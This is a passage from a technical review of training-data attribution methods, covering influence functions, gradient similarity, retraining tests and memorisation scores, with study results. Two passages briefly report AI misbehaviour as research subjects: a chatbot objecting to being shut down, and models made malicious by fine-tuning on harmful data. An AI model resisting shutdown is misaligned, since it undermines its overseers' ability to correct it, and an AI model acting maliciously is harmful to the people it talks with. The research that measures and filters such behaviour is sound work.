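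TrackStar's results show some sign of this effect. When a fact's two entities appeared together in more than 10,000 passages, fewer of the top results stated the fact or mentioned its entities. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts early, which left small gradients at the end of training. But they also point to faulty queries about common nouns, such as a query for the country that "City" is in, so the results are only weak evidence that small gradients are the cause.

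TRAK worked well when it had to pick the right sentence from about 300 candidates, but it almost never succeeded with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Chang and colleagues blame its choice of output function, the way it handles tokens, and its lack of normalisation. The low-loss penalty does not explain the failure, since its factor 1 − p, averaged over the tokens of a sentence, ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0 and made little difference.

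Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, found a very different result in a small model trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia. One training step on BM25's top ten passages changed the probability of text the model had generated by 57% on average, compared with 8.9% for TrackStar's and 8.8% for random passages. They ran TrackStar without query gradients in R, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result, because TrackStar beat BM25 without those gradients in Chang and colleagues' test on Wikipedia sentences. Berdoz and colleagues also used only 25 queries and counted falls in probability as well as rises.

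### Retraining without a grammatical phenomenon or a fact

A large effect from one extra training step does not show that a passage taught the model anything during pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this more directly by training one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without either the sentences containing a particular grammatical phenomenon or those supporting facts that the full model had learned. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences probably made the difference on these items, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

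The models had the GPT-2 architecture, with 125 million parameters for training sets of 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens and 356 million for larger ones, up to 5.6 billion. Each trained for one epoch. The grammar tests used pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature:

- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- **Negative polarity items:** "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
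- **Quantifiers after "there":** "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- **Wh-islands:** "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

Sindlinger and colleagues compared GradSim, the cosine between projected loss gradients at the final checkpoint, with TrackStar and K-FAC. All three used unit-length gradients and ranked training sentences by their score for the correct sentence minus their score for the incorrect one. The table gives accuracy for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, then the share of each method's top ten sentences that contained the phenomenon.

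| Phenomenon | Accuracy: full corpus | Accuracy: filtered corpus | Test pairs kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

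K-FAC was best on all four phenomena. BM25 recovered reflexives perfectly and matched K-FAC on wh-islands, but did worse on the other two. Its perfect score on reflexives is weak evidence about attribution, because the test sentences differ only in the reflexive word and the filter also identified reflexives by matching words.

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 relations between entities, such as a country and its capital. They considered only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences, and counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three differently worded templates. They removed every sentence that mentioned both entities of a learned fact, and sentences that mentioned only one of them unless that entity was too common.

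| Training corpus | Facts with enough support | Learned from full corpus | Learned from filtered corpus | Facts kept for attribution | Best recovery rate in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, 5.6 billion tokens | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 35% |
| Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 26% |

TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. BM25 did worse than the best gradient method, but the ranking method put it at a disadvantage. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels the word "Paris", so BM25 matches only on "France". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their score for the correct answer alone, BM25 improved substantially.

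Engineers who want to explain an ordinary output often have no matching incorrect sentence to compare it with. Using only the correct sentence gave similar rankings for quantifiers, wh-islands and facts, but much worse rankings for reflexives and negative polarity items.

Even when the recovery rate is low, some of the other top-ranked sentences may be relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to use "himself" after "the boy". In the Wikipedia experiment, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, while 19% mentioned both. Sentences with one entity may teach the model which answers are common, even if they don't state the fact.

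The filters also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, the wh-island filter's precision and recall were only 62%, so some apparent misses may have been correct. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed and scored about 5 million sampled sentences instead of the full corpus.

The study is good evidence that gradient methods can find data responsible for what a pretrained model learned, but not that they find most of it. Fitting the training data almost exactly probably did not cause the misses, because the models trained for only one epoch and Sindlinger and colleagues had removed repeated sentences from Common Corpus. Some misses came from the scoring method. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top results for Wikipedia facts. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing by gradient length, which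 gives a single mention more weight in a short text.

### Matches in form instead of content

Gradient similarity can also reflect the form of an answer more than its subject. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated the two by rewriting questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and JSON. They computed the gradients of 64 answers for each of the 35 resulting datasets.

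One study divided the average cosine between the gradients of two datasets by √(c_A c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average cosines within each dataset. This corrects for noise in individual gradients. For example, if c_A is 0.25 and c_B is 0.16, a raw cosine of 0.08 becomes 0.4.

Different benchmarks in the same format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4, while the same benchmark questions in two types of format had a cosine near zero. This is probably because a multiple-choice answer trains the model to produce a letter, whatever the question is about.

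Kim and colleagues found that format mattered more than subject in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, at checkpoints from early pretraining onwards, and after several kinds of fine-tuning. The training loss would have changed greatly over this range, so the level of fit does not explain the pattern.

Selection methods also favor examples whose format matches the target's. LESS chooses fine-tuning data by the cosine between training gradients and gradients from a target task. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, letter answers were 3.7 times as common among its selections as in the pool. These examples may have a real influence, because training on letter answers can help a model answer multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues dispute that the selected examples must teach the skills the target requires.

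The results do not rule out differences in content between examples with the same format, and they do not test methods that correct for curvature. Reducing the weight of a shared template can help. When TrackStar did this on Wikipedia sentences by adding query gradients to its R matrix, the share of queries with a supporting sentence in the top ten rose from 40.6% to 49.6%.

Larger models may depend less on shared wording. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* ranked training sequences by their estimated influence on a chatbot's objection to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" with the query. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay. Influence still fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in reverse order, so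 these models remained sensitive to form.

A relevant passage may rank low because its final loss is small. An engineer can check for this by scoring the same passages at an earlier checkpoint, when their tokens still had a high loss. If the passage ranks much higher there, its close fit at the end of training is a likely cause of its low final rank. If the ranking still follows length or answer format, the engineer needs a different query or scoring method.

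### Attribution to a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the query so that it describes a trait instead of a particular string of words. Inside a language model, each layer represents the text as a vector of activations. Researchers can often find a direction v in which these activations increase when the text shows a trait such as malice. Concept Influence replaces the output in the influence formula with the activation in that direction:

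∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

where a(x) is the activation vector for the test input x. The score estimates how removing example i would change the strength of the trait.

This can reduce the influence of irrelevant wording in the query, but small residuals remain a problem because the formula still contains the training example's loss gradient. Two faster alternatives avoid that gradient. The vector filter scores an example by v · a(xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is the training response. Projection difference subtracts from this score the same quantity for the model's own response, so it gives zero if the model already produces yᵢ. An engineer can compute both before fine-tuning, when the model has not yet fitted the new examples.

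Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half harmful or incorrect. Models trained on such data can become malicious in unrelated conversations. The researchers removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the models, and had another language model rate how malicious their answers were. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The faster methods were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on incorrect solutions to maths problems.

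| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The times for the two influence methods do not include computing the inverse Hessian.

On a real dataset of conversations with an assistant, the simplest method, the vector filter, did best. Fine-tuning on all the data raised the malice rating from 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Fine-tuning only on the 5% that the filter rated safest gave a rating of 0.8 and the same score for following instructions. The ratings were low throughout, so this is only modest evidence of a safety benefit. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when Kowal and colleagues kept more than 10% of the data. It did slightly worse when they kept very little, though that difference was within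 the margin of error.

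## Testing an attribution by retraining

The direct test of an attribution score is to change the training data, train again and compare the result with the score. A single comparison proves little because results vary randomly between training runs.

### The test in order

1. Fix the output to explain. Choose a test input and a number that varies smoothly, such as the log-odds of the correct class. The predicted class is a poor choice because it changes only when the output crosses a decision boundary. The scores must refer to the same number, since an example that raises the correct class's log-odds lowers the loss.
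2. Choose which examples to remove, singly or in groups. Include low-ranked and random ones, because testing only the top of the list cannot reveal important examples that the method missed.
3. Train several networks on the full data and several without the chosen examples. Vary the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the batch order, and keep the number of training steps the same.
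4. Compute the standard deviation of the output across seeds, with and without the examples.
5. Subtract the average output of the full-data networks from the average without the examples, and compare the difference with the score in sign, rank and size.

Averaging over retrainings with different seeds measures the average effect of a change in the training data. *MAGIC* divides the error in predicting the result of retraining into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from the seed, which no choice of data explains. To test an attribution for one network, a single retraining with the same seed is enough if the training run is repeatable.

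Removing a group of examples makes the effect easier to detect. If ten examples each change the output by 0.05 standard deviations and their effects add up, removing all ten changes it by 0.5, which takes a hundredth as many runs to detect. However, the result does not show how much each example contributed.

### How many runs are needed

Suppose the output has a standard deviation of s between runs, and removing an example changes its average by 0.5s. With m runs on each dataset, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

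s√(2/m)

A common standard is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and require an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The effect must then be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the detection rate), so

0.5s = 2.8 × s√(2/m), which gives m = 2 × (2.8/0.5)² ≈ 63

The test therefore takes 63 runs with the example and 63 without it. With one run of each, the measured difference would have the wrong sign 36% of the time. Detecting an effect of s takes 16 runs per dataset, while detecting an effect of 0.1s takes about 1,570.

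The same full-data networks can be reused for every removal, so testing ten examples takes 63 + 630 = 693 runs. An engineer who tests 100 examples at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms. Lowering the level to 0.05% per example fixes this but raises m to about 150.

Pairing can reduce the number of networks needed. If each network trained without the example shares its seed with one trained on all the data, and the outputs in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, then 32 pairs are enough. The engineer has to measure that correlation, because a small change early in training can make the two runs diverge.

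Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of removing a single training image stands out from this noise. They trained small convolutional networks on 150 MNIST images from three classes and on 500 CIFAR-10 images, left out each training image in turn, and tested the effect on every test image. Each test used ten training runs with five late checkpoints per run. With random starting parameters, the p-values averaged 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10, far above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. When only the batch order varied between runs, they averaged 0.025 and 0.487.

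If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values averaging about 0.5. The higher CIFAR-10 value suggests that the test overstated the noise, perhaps because it did not pair networks that shared starting parameters. The results are still good evidence that ten runs are too few for most single removals, even on tiny datasets. But some pairs of training and test images showed clear effects in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods on those pairs.

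They also found that the cosine between loss gradients was much more stable than the effect it was supposed to estimate, with an average p-value of 0.003 on MNIST against 0.331 for retraining. A method's scores can therefore be stable even when the effect of removing an example is not. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* points out that noise alone can produce a low correlation with single removals, so a low correlation does not prove that a method is bad.

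### Subsampled influence and memorisation

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to use each trained network to test every example at once. They train many networks on random subsets containing 70% of the data. For training example i and test example j, they then compute

influence = (share of networks trained with i that classify j correctly) − (share of networks trained without i that do)

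The memorisation score is the same quantity, with the training example also used as the test example. It is close to 1 if networks get the example right only when they train on it. A positive influence means the training example helps, so its sign is opposite to that of the removal effect.

With 4,000 networks, each example is in about 2,800 training subsets and absent from about 1,200. Feldman and Zhang's error bound then implies a typical error of at most 0.035, or 0.049 with 2,000 networks. They used 4,000 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet. Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs to reach an error of 0.1 on 50,000 examples.

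Subsampling measures an example's effect when 30% of the data is missing, which is slightly different from its effect in the full dataset. Suppose a test image is classified correctly whenever at least one of two duplicate training images is present. Removing one duplicate from the full dataset has no effect, but its subsampled influence is about 0.3, the chance that the other is absent. This can help an engineer find redundant examples that matter together.

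About 32% of ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when the same number of random images were removed. The memorised images included mislabelled images, outliers, and unusual images that helped the network classify similar test images.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

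| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test images in these pairs | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 1,298 |

A search through millions of pairs of training and test images will find some high scores by chance. When the CIFAR-100 search was repeated with two separate sets of 2,000 networks, about 82% of the pairs found in each search also appeared in the other. Retraining 100 times without the training images in the pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 affected test images from 72.1% to 45.4%, but lowered accuracy on the whole test set only from 76.1% to 73.5%. This is strong evidence that the selected images matter as a group and that almost all of their benefit goes to a small number of test images.

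### Why memorised examples are the hard case

A network trained on a memorised example fits it, so the example's final loss gradient can be as small as that of an easy one. The difference appears only in networks trained without it. Suppose a classifier gives the correct labels of a typical and an unusual training image these probabilities:

| Training image | Probability when trained on it | Probability when trained without it | Change in log-odds on removal |
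|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.999 | 0.998 | −0.7 |
| Unusual | 0.999 | 0.05 | −9.9 |

The slope of the loss is 0.001 for both images, so their final loss gradients may be equally small. The unusual image's high leverage could still distinguish it, unless damping or projection hides that leverage.

Retraining only the last layer takes less computation but misses most memorised images. Feldman and Zhang tried this on CIFAR-100 with features from a network trained on the full dataset, which made each training run 720 times faster. They found 38 images with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The earlier layers had already learned to place memorised images close to others in their class, so removing an image from the last layer's training set did not remove most of its effect.

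Feldman and Zhang published their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found that different architectures with similar accuracy produced similar scores. An engineer working with those datasets can therefore choose memorised examples for a test without first training thousands of networks.

### Noise in the linear datamodelling score

Networks trained on random subsets can also supply a linear datamodelling score, which compares their outputs with the sums of attribution scores. But seed noise lowers this score even for a perfect attribution method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for the Pearson version:

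measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + v/R)

R is the number of seeds per subset, and v is the variance between seeds divided by the variance from the choice of subset. The last two columns show the formula's results for their median values of v.

| Network and data | v | Highest possible correlation, 1 seed | Highest possible correlation, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
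| BERT, QNLI (question answering) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A five-seed correlation of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 would be 0.58 without noise, so scores from different datasets or different numbers of seeds are not directly comparable.

To correct for the noise, the engineer computes the variance across seeds within each subset, averages it over subsets and divides by R. Subtracting the result from the variance of the subset averages gives an estimate of the variance due to the data, which the engineer uses in place of the observed variance when computing the correlation. Two seeds per subset are enough, and in tests on all three networks the correction reproduced the standard five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

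Using few subsets also biases the Spearman correlation. With ten subsets and a true value of 0.5, it comes out about 0.04 too low on average if the data are roughly Gaussian. If ρ is the measured Spearman correlation, τ is Kendall's rank correlation on the same data and M is the number of subsets, the corrected value is

((M + 1)ρ − 3τ) / (M − 2)

Vary and colleagues found that, for TRAK on CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it when averaged over many test images. For a single image with a true correlation near zero, the standard error with 32 subsets is still about 0.18.

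### What a good linear datamodelling score can hide

Influence functions can rank the effects of removing training data well while predicting the sizes of those effects poorly. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested them on regularised logistic regression with five datasets. The experiments removed 1,700 groups of training examples per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Most groups consisted of similar examples, so that removing them would change the model. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small, often by a large margin. The paper also constructs cases in which the underestimation has no fixed limit, so good rankings on real data do not guarantee good rankings elsewhere.

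Plotting measured changes against predicted ones reveals this problem. A fitted line with a slope of 1 means the predictions are the right size on average, and a slope of 10 means they are ten times too small. The predictions go on the horizontal axis so that seed noise in the measured changes does not bias the slope.

The score also depends on how much data each retraining removes. Suppose a prediction is supported by three near-identical images and fails only when all three are missing. Random subsets with half of the data lack all three about one time in eight, but subsets that leave out 1% lack them about once in a million. A method could score well on the smaller removals without detecting that the three images matter. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which attributes concepts in image generators, describes a similar problem with attributes such as eyeglasses that appear in over half of the training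 images. The probability of generating the attribute may change sharply only after enough examples are removed. The engineer should therefore test the method by removing the same share of data as the intended use would.

Averaging over test inputs can conceal failures on memorised examples. In CIFAR-100, 888 of the 10,000 test images belonged to a high-influence pair. If a method had a linear datamodelling score of zero on these images and 0.50 on the rest, its average would still be 0.46. It is better to report the score for these images separately.

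Even with half-size subsets, a method may score well on a single test image despite missing an influential training image. Suppose one training image changes the output by as much as the standard deviation that all the others produce together across these subsets. A method that assigns this image zero influence but predicts everything else perfectly still has a Pearson correlation of 0.89.

Summed scores also leave out interactions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that outputs can depend on the training subset in different ways and still have identical attribution scores. For example, one output might be 1 if either of two images is present, and another only if both are. Each image has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both cases, but removing one of the two images lowers only the second output to 0.

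### Cheaper checks

**Finding mislabelled examples.** The engineer flips some labels and checks whether those examples rank highly. The ranking often uses self-influence, the estimated effect of an example on its own loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* used it to find mislabelled images in the original MNIST data. Success shows that the scores can pick out unusual labels, but not that they identify the training examples behind a particular prediction. High self-influence also doesn't prove that a label is wrong, since Feldman and Zhang found high memorisation scores for unusual but useful images. Park and colleagues warn that results on tasks like this one may depend too much on how the task is set up.

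**Retrieving similar examples.** *Concept-TRAK* checks whether the top-ranked training images contain the concept in question. Retraining would be impractical in this case. A linear datamodelling score often requires 64 or more models, and training one basic text-to-image model takes about eight GPU-days, so the total would be roughly 500 GPU-days. Retrieval shows that the top-ranked images are relevant to the concept, but some of them may be redundant, and the model may also depend on images that look different. The test is stronger if retraining has already shown that the target examples matter, as in the controlled language-model study described earlier.

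The brittleness test counts how many top-ranked examples an engineer must remove from the training data before retraining flips a prediction. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) includes it among its evaluations. The test needs less retraining than a full linear datamodelling score when there are few predictions to check. A small count shows that the removed group matters, provided that removing the same number of random examples flips the prediction less often. It does not show that the examples within the group are ranked correctly, or that a smaller group would not also flip the prediction.

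### Diagnosing common problems

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next checks |
|---|---|---|
| All scores are near zero | The final residuals are almost zero, or the damping is much larger than the curvature | Inspect the residuals; compute scores at earlier checkpoints; retrain without a few examples that ranked highly there |
| High-loss examples top every list | The scores contain the slope of the loss, so examples with large gradients dominate | Normalise the gradients and compare the lists; retrain without the high-loss examples and see whether many predictions change or only this one |
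| Scores change with damping | Directions with little curvature dominate the inverse matrix | Repeat the scores over a range of damping values; test the examples whose ranks change most by retraining |
| Scores change with the seed | Networks depend on different examples, the removal effect is smaller than the noise, or the random projection is too small | Repeat the projection on one network; average scores over several networks; measure the noise between retrainings; fix the seed if the question concerns one network |
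| Ranks are correct but sizes are wrong | High leverage, damping, normalised gradients or interactions within groups | Fit the slope of measured against predicted changes; apply the leverage correction if the fit is not exact; compare single and group removals |
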